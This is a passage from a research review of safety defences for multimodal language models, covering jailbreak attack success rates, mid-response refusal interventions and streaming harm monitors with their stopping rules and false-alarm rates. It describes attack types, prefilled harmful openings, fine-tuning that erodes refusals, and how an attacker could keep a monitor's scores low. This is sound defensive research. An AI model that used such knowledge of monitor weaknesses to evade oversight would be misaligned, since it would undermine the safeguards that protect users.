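An extra step before the harmful request sometimes reduces attack success. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (May 2026), Tian, Hu and colleagues had models solve a harmless visual problem with an image tool, a program that processes a picture and returns a new one. The harmful request followed in the next turn with its own image, so the models did not use the tool while reasoning about that request.

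The researchers used 202 requests from MM-SafetyBench and scored only the final answer. In one control, the model answered the request directly. In another, the researchers put a text-only turn before the request to test whether any completed exchange would have the same effect.

| Model | Direct answer | After a text-only turn | After using an image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 22.3% |
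| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |

Attack success fell in all seven models after they used the tool, but changed little after the text-only turn. A text-only turn on a harmful topic did not lower attack success on average either, so an earlier warning about harm does not explain the drop.

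Tian and colleagues then tested whether the returned picture was responsible. For Qwen3-VL-235B, they kept the record of the tool call but replaced the picture. Attack success was 24.8% with a harmless picture, 26.2% with one that looked unsafe and 25.7% with a blank or noisy one, all close to the original 23.8%. Supplying a generated picture without a tool call left the rate at 35.6% to 38.1%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on both calling a tool and receiving an image, whatever the image shows.

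Their proposed mechanism is a shift in the model's internal activations. They define the image-tool safety vector as the average difference between the activations for the same request with and without earlier tool use:

v = average of (h_tool − h_direct)

They also calculate a safety direction u, the average activations for safe responses minus the average for unsafe ones. If v points partly along u, using the tool moves each request towards the safe side, but only requests near the boundary can cross it.

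Experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B partly support this account. Adding the safety direction to the model's activations when it answered directly reduced attack success from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as using the tool did. Subtracting the same direction after tool use raised attack success from 24.8% to 31.7%. A safety direction calculated from the responses after tool use reduced attack success on direct answers only to 34.5%. The researchers did not add v itself. The experiments show that safety directions can change the model's behaviour, but they do not establish that tool use works by moving activations along such a direction.

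The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since five runs of Qwen3-VL-8B with identical settings gave rates between 17.3% and 24.8%. The score records only whether an answer was unsafe, so it does not separate refusals from vague or mistaken answers. Sorting the safe answers as Chen and colleagues did would show whether tool use made the models more cautious or less capable. The tool in this study returned ordinary pictures, whereas a tool that fetches outside content can also bring in malicious instructions.

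### When extra steps hurt and when they help

The harm is clearest when someone other than the model controls the added steps. A user can challenge a refusal, or a prewritten conversation can show the assistant already cooperating. In both cases the added text gives the model a reason to comply, so the harm cannot be attributed to the number of turns.

Extra steps help most clearly when the model uses them to work out what it has been asked to do. The effort results show this for text, where the benefit was largest for the longest inputs. GPT-5.1's high refusal rate on the multi-image test is consistent with this explanation, although that model differs from the others in many ways besides its reasoning. The image-tool result does not fit, because the tool call was unrelated to the harmful request.

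On present evidence, hiding a harmful aim reduces safety more than adding steps does. In the study by Fu and colleagues, hiding the aim lowered the share of safe results by 45 points with no added text, while merging the DailySafe conversations into one request changed the average by about one point. But those figures come from different tasks, and only the DailySafe test used images. A direct comparison would keep the harmful aim and images the same, and vary whether the aim is presented openly or in pieces and whether the request takes one message or several. Researchers would add harmless filler to keep the total input equal and record how much the model wrote in each condition. If the model were no less safe over several messages than in one when the aim was explicit, the failures in these benchmarks would be failures to recognise the aim.

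## Interventions that act while the model is writing

A longer response can make a harmful request easier to recognise, because the response spells out what the user asked for. Several groups have used this idea to build defences that interrupt or adjust the model as it writes and give it another chance to refuse, without changing its parameters. In tests, mostly on small open models, attack success often fell to a few per cent. Researchers mainly disagree about when to intervene, since the harm may be clearest after the model has written some of it.

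### Delayed safety awareness

*The Safety Reminder* introduced the term "delayed safety awareness" for cases where a model complies with a harmful request and acknowledges the danger only towards the end of its response. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B listed eight steps for bullying someone online and then warned that cyberbullying is a serious offence.

In the test of refusal phrases mentioned in the opening section, the researchers gave two models requests from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, with the harmful words inside the image. They recorded each phrase's position as a fraction of the response's length, and found that the phrases moved towards the end as they raised the maximum length. Among responses that a judge model had labelled harmful, signs of refusal became more common as the output got longer.

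The phrase list was broad. It included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot comply", but also "dangerous", "avoid" and "It is important to note". A harmful answer can use the word "avoid" in its instructions, and a longer answer has more chances to contain any of these phrases. A low token limit can also cut off a closing warning. The data show that these models often attach warnings to harmful answers, but are weaker evidence that recognition grows steadily with each token.

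Tang, Xin and colleagues, in the 2026 version of this work, *SafetyReminder*, instead found that safety-related words clustered at the start and end of responses and were rare in the middle. When they supplied a harmful opening, these words shifted towards the end. They conclude that the opening temporarily suppresses the model's awareness of harm, which returns as the response closes.

A closing warning does not undo the harm. If the response is streamed, the user has the instructions before the warning appears. An operator who waits for each response to finish before showing it could still use the warning as a reason to withhold it.

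### Where in the response the signal can be read

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found more direct evidence that harm becomes easier to detect as a response gets longer, though only at particular tokens. Using text-only requests, they stopped harmful and harmless responses at several depths and compared the model's internal activations at two places. The first was the last token of the response so far. The second was an assistant header, the short string of special tokens that chat software puts before each of the model's turns, which they inserted partway through the response.

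In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at depth zero, before the response began. Deeper into the response, they separated clearly at the inserted header but overlapped even more at the last token. Across several model families, a linear classifier using activations at the header was more than 99.5% accurate on validation examples, while one using activations at the last token did consistently worse.

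Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shallow alignment. Safety training teaches a model to decide, immediately after the header, whether to refuse. Inserting the header again makes the model decide again, this time with its partial response in view. A longer partial response contains more harmful text to judge, so the improvement probably comes from that text and not from length itself.

Two studies with images found a similar weakness at ordinary tokens. Tang and colleagues used 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording but different images. In both their models, the activations for the two groups were distinct at the first generated token but mixed partway through the response. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear separation in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL only during the first few tokens. A detector that reads only the newest token could therefore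 miss harm in the middle of a response, even when the model could recognise it if prompted.

### Inserting a learned prompt

The method of Tang and colleagues uses a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that training adjusts directly and that need not correspond to any words. Theirs is four tokens long. After every 16 tokens of the response, the software temporarily appends the soft prompt, and a classifier reads the resulting activations. If the classifier's score for harm exceeds 0.8, the prompt stays in place and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the software removes it and the response continues as before. (In the preprint, the classifier read the activations first, and the software added the prompt only after an alarm.)

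The researchers trained the soft prompt on 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples. For the harmful ones, they cut a harmful answer at a random point, inserted the prompt and trained it to make the model refuse. For the harmless ones, they trained it to let the answer continue as if nothing had been inserted.

The table gives attack success on three benchmarks and under three kinds of attack, with responses of up to 256 tokens.

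| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 74.9% | 2.6% | 26.6% | 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| SPA-VL | 45.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Attack through the image | 86.6% | 4.4% | 97.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack through the text | 94.0% | 5.0% | 79.0% | 9.0% |
| Attack through both | 97.0% | 4.0% | 82.0% | 9.0% |

A further experiment on LLaVA showed that activations that signal harm are not enough to make a model refuse. Across four of these tests, attacks succeeded 78.4% of the time on average without a defence. Training the soft prompt only to help the classifier detect harm lowered the average to just 74.7%. Training it only to produce the right text lowered the average to 19.7%, and training it for both goals lowered it to 6.2%.

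Longer intervals between checks let more harmful content through. Shorter ones need more computation, and Tang and colleagues chose 16 tokens as a compromise.

### Reopening the model's turn

Zhang and colleagues based two defences on their finding about the header. In the first, called rethinking, the software copies the response at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original. This version needs no training. In the second, a linear classifier reads the activations at the inserted header and stops the response if it detects harm.

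To test both far into an answer, the researchers supplied the beginning of a long harmful answer and measured how often each defence led to a refusal. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens. The second row shows the method of Qi and colleagues, who had trained models to switch to a refusal within the first 100 tokens.

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
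|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Training to refuse partway | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Classifier at the header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The classifier stayed near 100% for up to 2,500 harmful tokens. Rethinking also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025. Without rethinking, that model refused less than 25% of the time when 100 harmful tokens were already in place, but with rethinking it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. Rethinking depends on how well the model has learned to refuse. On a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, it often failed to produce a refusal although the classifier still detected the harm.

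The classifier's near-perfect scores may partly reflect the choice of data. According to the appendix, both its harmful training examples and the harmful answers in this test came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, while its harmless examples came from two public collections. The classifier could therefore have learned something about the unsafe model's style. But style alone would not easily explain its results, because it also worked when the tested models wrote the harmful text themselves in response to attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate of four common attacks fell from more than 50% to 2%.

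In those attack tests, the software ran a check every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as blocked if any check raised an alarm. A response stopped after 400 harmful tokens therefore scored the same as one stopped after 25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful text can appear before the cutoff.

A check by the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds at any depth, roughly the time the model needs to generate one more token. One check per 100 tokens would therefore add about 1% to generation time. Rethinking can add up to 20 tokens per check, or up to 20% at the same interval. The classifier needs access to the model's activations, which some hosted services do not provide.

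### Redirecting a reasoning trace

SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, applies the same approach to multimodal reasoning models. After each reasoning step, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scores the trace so far on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink rejects the latest step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again.

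To find the phrase, the researchers showed GPT-4 some unsafe traces and asked for short corrections. They compared the suggestions by how often the next step became safe and how much each phrase changed the model's predictions. Phrases that only asked the model to think again, without mentioning safety, left the scores below the threshold.

The researchers tested six models on four benchmarks. They generated three responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any response contained harm in its trace or answer. On JailbreakV-28K, which pairs attack prompts with varied images, LlamaV-o1's attack success rate fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. On Hades, which puts the harmful content in the image, R1-Onevision's rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The 500 examples used to choose the phrase came from the same four benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on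 new kinds of request. The choice of safety classifier made little difference, as the LlamaV-o1 result was 4.82% when Qwen's guard model replaced Llama Guard.

To find out how long the defence had to stay active, the researchers allowed it to intervene only during the first m steps of the trace. They tried this with LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on Hades and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three cases, attack success fell steeply and then levelled off by the third step, often by the second. (The figure of 5.74% for LlamaV-o1 comes from the full method, with no limit on the number of steps.)

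This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that the first sentences of a trace often determine whether a model refuses. But every condition that allowed interventions allowed them at the first step, so the test shows that acting early is usually enough, not that acting only from the fourth step onwards would fail. The scoring also favours early action, because a trace that has already turned harmful counts as a success for the attacker even if the model then refuses.

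In the same experiments, average attack success across five of the models was 44.0% with normal reasoning, 31.1% with an empty trace and 5.3% with SafeThink. Removing the trace reduced attack success only about a third as much as SafeThink did, whereas in the text-only SafeChain tests it had made nearly all responses safe. Most of the risk in these multimodal models remained when they did not reason, which suggests that most of it comes from their training or the attacks themselves rather than from long traces. The empty trace also lowered accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 63.5% to 54.4%.

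### Why drawing more samples did not help

A simpler defence would be to generate several versions of each step and keep the safest. SafeThink tested this with R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 on Hades. Even the safest of 20 candidates stayed below the safety threshold. After the phrase was inserted, as few as two candidates were enough to cross it.

The reason is that sampling can only find steps that the model is reasonably likely to write. If each candidate has probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of k candidates is safe is

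1 − (1 − p)^k

After a harmful opening, the model can still write a safe continuation, but it hardly ever does. If an attack has reduced p, the probability that a sampled continuation is safe, to 0.1%, twenty candidates give a 2% chance of finding a safe one, and it would take nearly 700 to reach 50%. If adding a short phrase to the context raises p to 50%, two candidates give a 75% chance. These hypothetical values show why changing the context can work when extra sampling does not.

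### Acting on the first tokens

Some methods intervene only at the start of a response. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SafeCoDe. A separate judge model classifies the situation as safe or unsafe based on the request, the image and a caption of the image. For about the first five tokens, the software then raises the scores of words that typically begin a refusal if the situation is unsafe, and lowers them if it is safe.

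SafeCoDe also compares the model's token scores for the real image with its scores for a noisy copy:

adjusted score = score with the real image − α · score with the noisy image

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The subtraction favours words that depend on what the image shows. Liu and colleagues added the subtraction because some models seemed to ignore the image when deciding whether to refuse. In MSSBench's chat scenarios, Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled 7.3% of the unsafe situations correctly whether it was given the real image or a blank one.

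SafeCoDe raised the share of unsafe chat situations that Qwen3-VL-32B handled correctly from 12.8% to 37.0%, while the share for safe situations fell only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.0%. Removing the judge left the unsafe result almost unchanged at 37.3%, so the comparison of images produced most of that gain. The judge mattered much more in scenarios about a robot's actions, where the model handled 35.6% of unsafe situations correctly with it and 12.2% without it. Even with the full method, the model missed nearly two-thirds of the dangers in both the chat and robot scenarios. SafeCoDe makes its safety decision before the response begins, so it cannot correct that decision if the text later turns out to be harmful.

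SafeSteer, a method from Zeng and colleagues, changes how the model chooses each token. It takes the most likely candidates, computes the activations each would produce, and scores them with a probe trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tokens that begin a refusal score higher than tokens that continue a harmful answer, so choosing by score favours refusal. For harmful requests, SafeSteer also adjusts the activations at the end of the prompt to make up for the weaker signal that harmful images produce. The re-ranking can continue throughout the response, but Zeng and colleagues saw a clear separation only in the first few tokens, so most of the effect probably comes from the opening.

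On FigStep, SafeSteer reduced the attack success rate from 35.2% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 12.6% to 0.6% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 42.8% to 23.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Tang and colleagues' soft prompt reduced the rate to 2.6% for the same LLaVA model, although the undefended rates in the two studies differ. A likely explanation is that SafeSteer mostly selects among tokens that already have a high probability, which helps less if refusals are rarely among them, while the soft prompt is trained to produce a refusal.

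### Waiting for a draft

ECSO, which Zeng and colleagues used as a comparison, acts only after the model has finished its response. It has the model assess that response and, if it seems unsafe, replaces the image with a text description and has the model answer again. On Qwen2.5-VL, ECSO reduced the attack success rate on FigStep from 35.2% to 25.4%, but it slowed generation from 97.9 to 29.0 tokens per second, compared with 93.0 for SafeSteer.

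ETA (Evaluating Then Aligning), a method by Ding, Li and Zhang (2025), evaluates the image and the finished draft response. If it finds them unsafe, it starts a new response with a fixed phrase and builds the rest by choosing the best of several candidate sentences. The phrase changes which sentences the model is likely to write, so ETA does not depend on resampling alone.

A detector has the most evidence when it checks a finished draft, but the operator has to hold the text back until the check is complete. For an answer of several thousand tokens, the user could wait a minute or more to see the first word.

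### Detecting harm late and redirecting early

In the header experiments, harm was easiest to detect deep in a response, while SafeThink achieved most of its effect in the first three steps. These findings need not conflict, because the first concerns detecting harm and the second concerns redirecting the model. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens if the software reopens its turn. The evidence that late redirection is difficult comes from models that continue without such help. The clearer advantage of acting early is that the model has written less harmful text by then.

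The best time to intervene therefore depends on when a response turns harmful. If a response has a constant 1% chance of turning harmful in each 100 tokens, the total risk over 2,000 tokens is 18.2%. A defence that removes all the risk from only the first 100 tokens would lower the total to 17.4%. Checks that run throughout and catch 95% of harmful passages as they begin would lower it to about 1%. If the opening determines whether the response is harmful, as it often does for plain harmful requests, the early defence would remove nearly all the risk and later checks would add little. Later checks are needed when a long, mostly harmless answer contains one dangerous detail near the end.

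Holding back a small amount of text would ease the conflict. If the software checks every 16 tokens and releases each group only after its check, the text from a model writing 100 tokens per second is delayed by about 0.16 seconds. With checks every 100 tokens, the delay is one second. Holding text back protects the user only if the detector recognises the harm within the group being held. If the detector needs several hundred tokens, the software will already have released the earlier groups.

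When the reasoning trace is hidden, the operator's software can discard a harmful trace before the user sees any of it. Late detection then only wastes computation, unless the model can use tools while it reasons. In that case, the check has to come before each action, which is where Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header.

### Effects on harmless requests

Every check can also raise a false alarm. The table shows refusals of harmless requests and scores on MM-Vet, a test of general questions about images. Tang and colleagues counted refusals on MM-Vet, while Zeng and colleagues used a separate set of safe requests.

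| Method and model | Refusals before | After | MM-Vet score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.3% | 3.7% | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| Soft prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.7% | 4.1% | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| SafeSteer, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.8% | 14.0% | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| SafeSteer, Qwen2.5-VL | 21.3% | 15.4% | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| SafeSteer, Qwen3-VL | 22.2% | 11.3% | 46.6 | 56.0 |

SafeSteer reduced needless refusals but lowered the general score on two of the three models, so a low refusal rate does not guarantee useful answers. The soft prompt seems to have almost no side effects in these results, but in the preprint it lowered Qwen2-VL's score from 59.0 to 55.8 and raised its refusals from 1.4% to 4.6%. It also slowed generation by about 10%.

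SafeThink kept average accuracy on MathVista at 63.5% and increased response time by about 4%. Raising its safety threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy by 3.6 points, because SafeThink then interrupted steps that were already safe.

Ordinary questions are an easy test because few sound dangerous. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, SafeCoDe reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's refusals from 23.7% to 6.3% while increasing running time by 15–24%. On XSTest, a similar set of text requests, Zhang and colleagues' header classifier flagged 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's responses, and rethinking flagged 6.2%. Without a defence, the model refused 14.0% of these requests.

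None of this settles how often false alarms would occur in very long responses, but the preprint's detector test allows a rough estimate. The test used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, with up to 16 checks per response. On LLaVA, the detector caught 98.5% of the harmful prompts, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. If every harmless response had 16 independent checks, each equally likely to raise a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be about 0.9% per check. A 2,000-token response would then have 125 checks and a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. Real checks on the same text are not independent, and the soft prompt often lets a harmless answer continue after a false alarm. Still, a detector that works well at 256 tokens may need a stricter threshold at 2,000.

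### Attackers who know about the defence

The main tests of these methods used fixed benchmarks or attacks that try to make a model start a harmful answer. An attacker who knew about the defence would also try to keep the detector's score low while the model wrote. A defence can do very well against the first kind of attack and much worse against the second, so the attack success rates above may be lower than those a determined attacker would achieve.

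Zhang and colleagues came closest to attacking the defence itself when they trained the protected models further. Gemma-2-9B had been taught to refuse partway through an answer, but 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions cut its refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The header classifier still led to refusals more than 99% of the time after 1,000 steps, and about 90% of the time when the researchers trained Gemma on harmful answers instead. The signal at the header therefore survives changes to the model that were not aimed at it, but the test does not show whether it would survive training or a prompt search designed to remove it.

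These defences also require the operator to control the software that runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch the checks off, so the methods offer the most protection when a company runs the model on its own servers.

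## Separate monitors that read the output as it appears

The defences in the previous section give a model another chance to refuse. A streaming monitor doesn't rely on the model to refuse, because it is a separate classifier that scores the response for harm as the model writes it. The software stops the response when the scores are high enough. The monitor can stop harm that appears late without making the user wait for the whole response. But it has to judge unfinished text, and every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

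### Checking the request, the finished response or the stream

A check on the request runs before the model writes anything, so it misses harm that depends on how the answer develops. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into production instructions after several paragraphs.

A check on the finished response can detect harmful content that appears late in the text. But the user will already have seen that content unless the operator withholds the response until the check is done, which causes the long wait described in the previous section.

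A monitor that reads the output as it appears can stop a response partway through. But the same opening can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a dangerous procedure, so the monitor can stop a response that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the dangerous part.

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the three kinds of check in text-only tests with GPT-4o. They rewrote harmful requests with four known jailbreak methods, and separately measured how often each check blocked harmless requests that sound risky. The guards in the table are all 0.6-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family.

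| What the guard reads | Average attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 55.7% | 26.2% |
| Request and finished response | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| Response as it streams | 17.2% | 28.4% |

The small streaming monitor let the fewest attacks through but blocked the most harmless requests. A larger, 8-billion-parameter streaming monitor from the same family let through 24.0% of attacks and blocked 11.4% of harmless requests. The small monitor may therefore stop more attacks partly because it blocks more readily. The guards also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the check takes place.

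*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes pairing a classifier that checks requests with one that checks the output as it is generated. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of harmful and permitted content. The output classifier catches many common attacks, and the request classifier can block attempts to get around it.

### Learning to score unfinished text

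Most streaming monitors give each new token a score that estimates how likely the response is to be harmful, given the request and the text so far. Others score the text after each sentence. A stopping rule then turns the scores into a decision.

Training data usually label only whole responses. If a 500-token response is labeled harmful, the label doesn't show whether the harm began at token 1 or token 400. The simplest approach is to train a classifier on complete responses and run it on partial ones, but this works poorly, as the section on false alarms shows.

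Developers have several ways to get more precise labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of Alibaba's guard, one for complete text and a Stream version with an added component that classifies each token. Both use the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat controversial content. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers of the Stream version located the onset of harm by sampling continuations from every partial response, finding the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and having a language model confirm it. Anthropic's output classifier instead learned to predict the full response's label from each partial response.

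*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a monitor using only whole-response labels. The monitor learns to score the first 10 tokens as harmless and the last 10 according to the label. In between, training penalises frequent changes in the risk score and any fall in it. On the WildGuard text benchmark, adding these rules to a monitor that keeps a memory of earlier tokens hardly changed how well it classified finished responses. But when a single flagged token was enough to stop the response, the rules raised its F1 score from 0.51 to 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags. A perfect score is 1. The method assumes that harm never starts in the first 10 tokens, which is often false.

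In the first set of training data for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token. A monitor trained on such data can do well by classifying the request alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same request, and their first monitor classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Like a check on the request, such a monitor would miss harm that appears late in the response to an innocent request.

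To correct the shortcut, the researchers trained the monitor further on 106,043 responses that targeted its errors. They had built about half of the unsafe responses to turn harmful at a known point partway through. They then averaged the parameters of the original and retrained monitors. The average F1 score on six text benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%.

### Three stopping rules

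The simplest rule stops the response at the first token whose score passes a threshold, so a single mistaken score can end a harmless answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, propose the delay-k rule, which waits until the monitor has flagged k tokens in total. If c_j is the score of token j and θ is the threshold, the response stops at the first token i for which

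(number of tokens j ≤ i with c_j ≥ θ) ≥ k

The flagged tokens do not have to be consecutive. In tests of the SCM monitor, raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

A fixed k becomes stricter as responses get longer, because the count of flagged tokens never goes down. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently, and k is 5. It would stop about 5% of harmless responses at 2,000 tokens but nearly all of them at 20,000, where the expected number of false flags is 20. Counting only flags within a recent window would avoid this. The harmless responses in the researchers' dataset averaged about 216 words, too short for the problem to show.

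HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, uses a two-part rule. It stops at the first token t where

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70

where p_t is the estimated probability that the response is unsafe. The first part lets the monitor act on a very short harmful answer, and the second catches a gradual drift into harm. The decision is final, even if later scores fall. Lenin and colleagues rejected rules that require a long run of high scores because such rules can't stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. Benchmarks contain few responses that short, so average scores would hide the weakness.

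*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the text one sentence at a time. The software holds back each new sentence while the monitor reads the request and the response so far, and displays the sentence only if it passes. The model writes the next sentence during the check. In a timing simulation, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, the checks added a total of 36 milliseconds to the response. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds.

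### Stopping at the right moment

In published results, these monitors often catch harmful responses early. SCM read 18% of a harmful response on average before stopping it. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports that when its monitor detected a harmful response, it did so within the first tenth of the tokens 86.3% of the time. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

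These figures measure how far into the response a monitor stops it, not how soon after harmful content begins. If the harmful content begins in the tenth sentence, a monitor that stops the response there fails the two-sentence measure, while one that reacts to the request passes. The results show that these monitors act early, but not that they detect harm when it appears.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the more useful comparison, between where monitors stopped and where human annotators marked the first unsafe token. It used 300 text responses, chosen because the harmful passages were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B tended to stop before the marked token, while the NExT-Guard monitor stopped closer to it. This monitor takes features that an existing tool extracts from a guard model's activations, selects those that best separate safe from unsafe whole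 responses, and adds up their weighted strength at each token.

Stopping before the marked token can be correct. The onset labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream marked the point where harm had become likely, which can come before any harmful words. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explicitly trains a text monitor to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are. The paper reports that this monitor stops on time more often and misses fewer responses than a comparable monitor trained to find the boundary. Stopping on a forecast can prevent the harmful passage from appearing, but it will also stop some responses that would have turned out safe. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops of the two rival monitors to alarming keywords, but a test on responses that do turn harmful can't show whether an early stop was a good forecast or an overreaction that happened to be right.

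PGuard's developers ran that test on harmless responses, and NExT-Guard did badly. It flagged 44% of responses to two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 0.45% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. They had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves and ran it on a different model, so the result may understate its quality. Still, a monitor with good timing on harmful responses can raise many false alarms on safe ones.

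Yu and colleagues report both kinds of result for SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. A false alarm here means the monitor flagged a safe response at any point.

| Test set | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
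| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |

SentGuard's average false alarm rate was 7.41%. The 4.8% for StreamSafe is calculated from that average and the other four rates. SentGuard's speed advantage was largest on WildGuardTest and StreamSafe. Much of this advantage comes from training on partial responses. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, it caught 61.3% of unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two sentences instead of 88.7%.

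### Reasoning traces

Guards designed for complete text can perform badly when they check a response as it appears. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of reasoning traces followed by answers. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which is designed for complete text, had an F1 score of 95.3% on whole StreamSafe responses. When it checked the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at some point. WildGuard-7B and Llama Guard 3, also designed for complete text, flagged 45.2% and 59.4%, respectively.

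A likely reason is that a safe trace often describes the harmful request before the decision to refuse it, so a monitor that has only the first two sentences misses the refusal. SentGuard was trained on partial traces from the same collection, so its 4.8% may be lower than it would be on traces from an unfamiliar model.

The Qwen3Guard evaluation also covered harm in reasoning traces, using traces and answers from several reasoning models that people had labeled. On this set, the 4-billion-parameter version that classifies complete text scored 84.0% F1, compared with 59.3% for Llama Guard 4, which is three times as large. These scores are for finished responses, so they don't show how early a monitor would have flagged harm.

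### False alarms in long responses

False alarms add up over a response, as exposure does. The table shows how many harmless responses a monitor would stop if each check had a 0.1% false alarm rate and errors at different checks were independent.

| One check every | Harmless responses stopped at 2,000 tokens | At 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3.9% (40 checks) | 33.0% (400 checks) |
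| 10 tokens | 18.1% (200 checks) | 86.5% (2,000 checks) |
| 1 token | 86.5% (2,000 checks) | over 99.9% (20,000 checks) |

A monitor that checks a 20,000-token response every 50 tokens would need a false alarm rate of about one in 40,000 per check to keep the chance of any false alarm in the response at 1%.

In practice, errors are correlated across checks. The checks at tokens 1,000 and 1,050 cover the same request and almost the same response, so a phrase that causes an error at one will probably cause an error at the other. False alarms also cluster in certain subjects. Suppose that 1% of harmless responses discuss a sensitive subject and have a 10% false alarm rate per check, while the rest have none. The average per check is again 0.1%, but the monitor would stop only about 1% of harmless responses at either length. Nearly all the people affected would be those with legitimate questions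 about that subject, such as a nurse asking about overdose thresholds.

The experiments by Li, Sheng and colleagues show both effects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter text classifier on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it checked each one only at the end. Checking after every token under the delay-k rule raised this rate to 36.8%. If each response had received 200 or more checks with independent errors at a 6.7% rate, the classifier would have wrongly flagged more than 80% of harmless responses, even with k = 10. SCM, which was trained on token labels, wrongly flagged only 2.3%.

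This correlation limits what a stopping rule can do, because requiring several high scores in a row filters out isolated errors but not persistent ones. If 1% of harmless tokens score above 0.70, stopping at the first such token would end virtually all harmless responses of 2,000 tokens. Requiring two in a row would stop about 18% of them if the errors are independent, but more than 99% if each high score is followed by another half the time.

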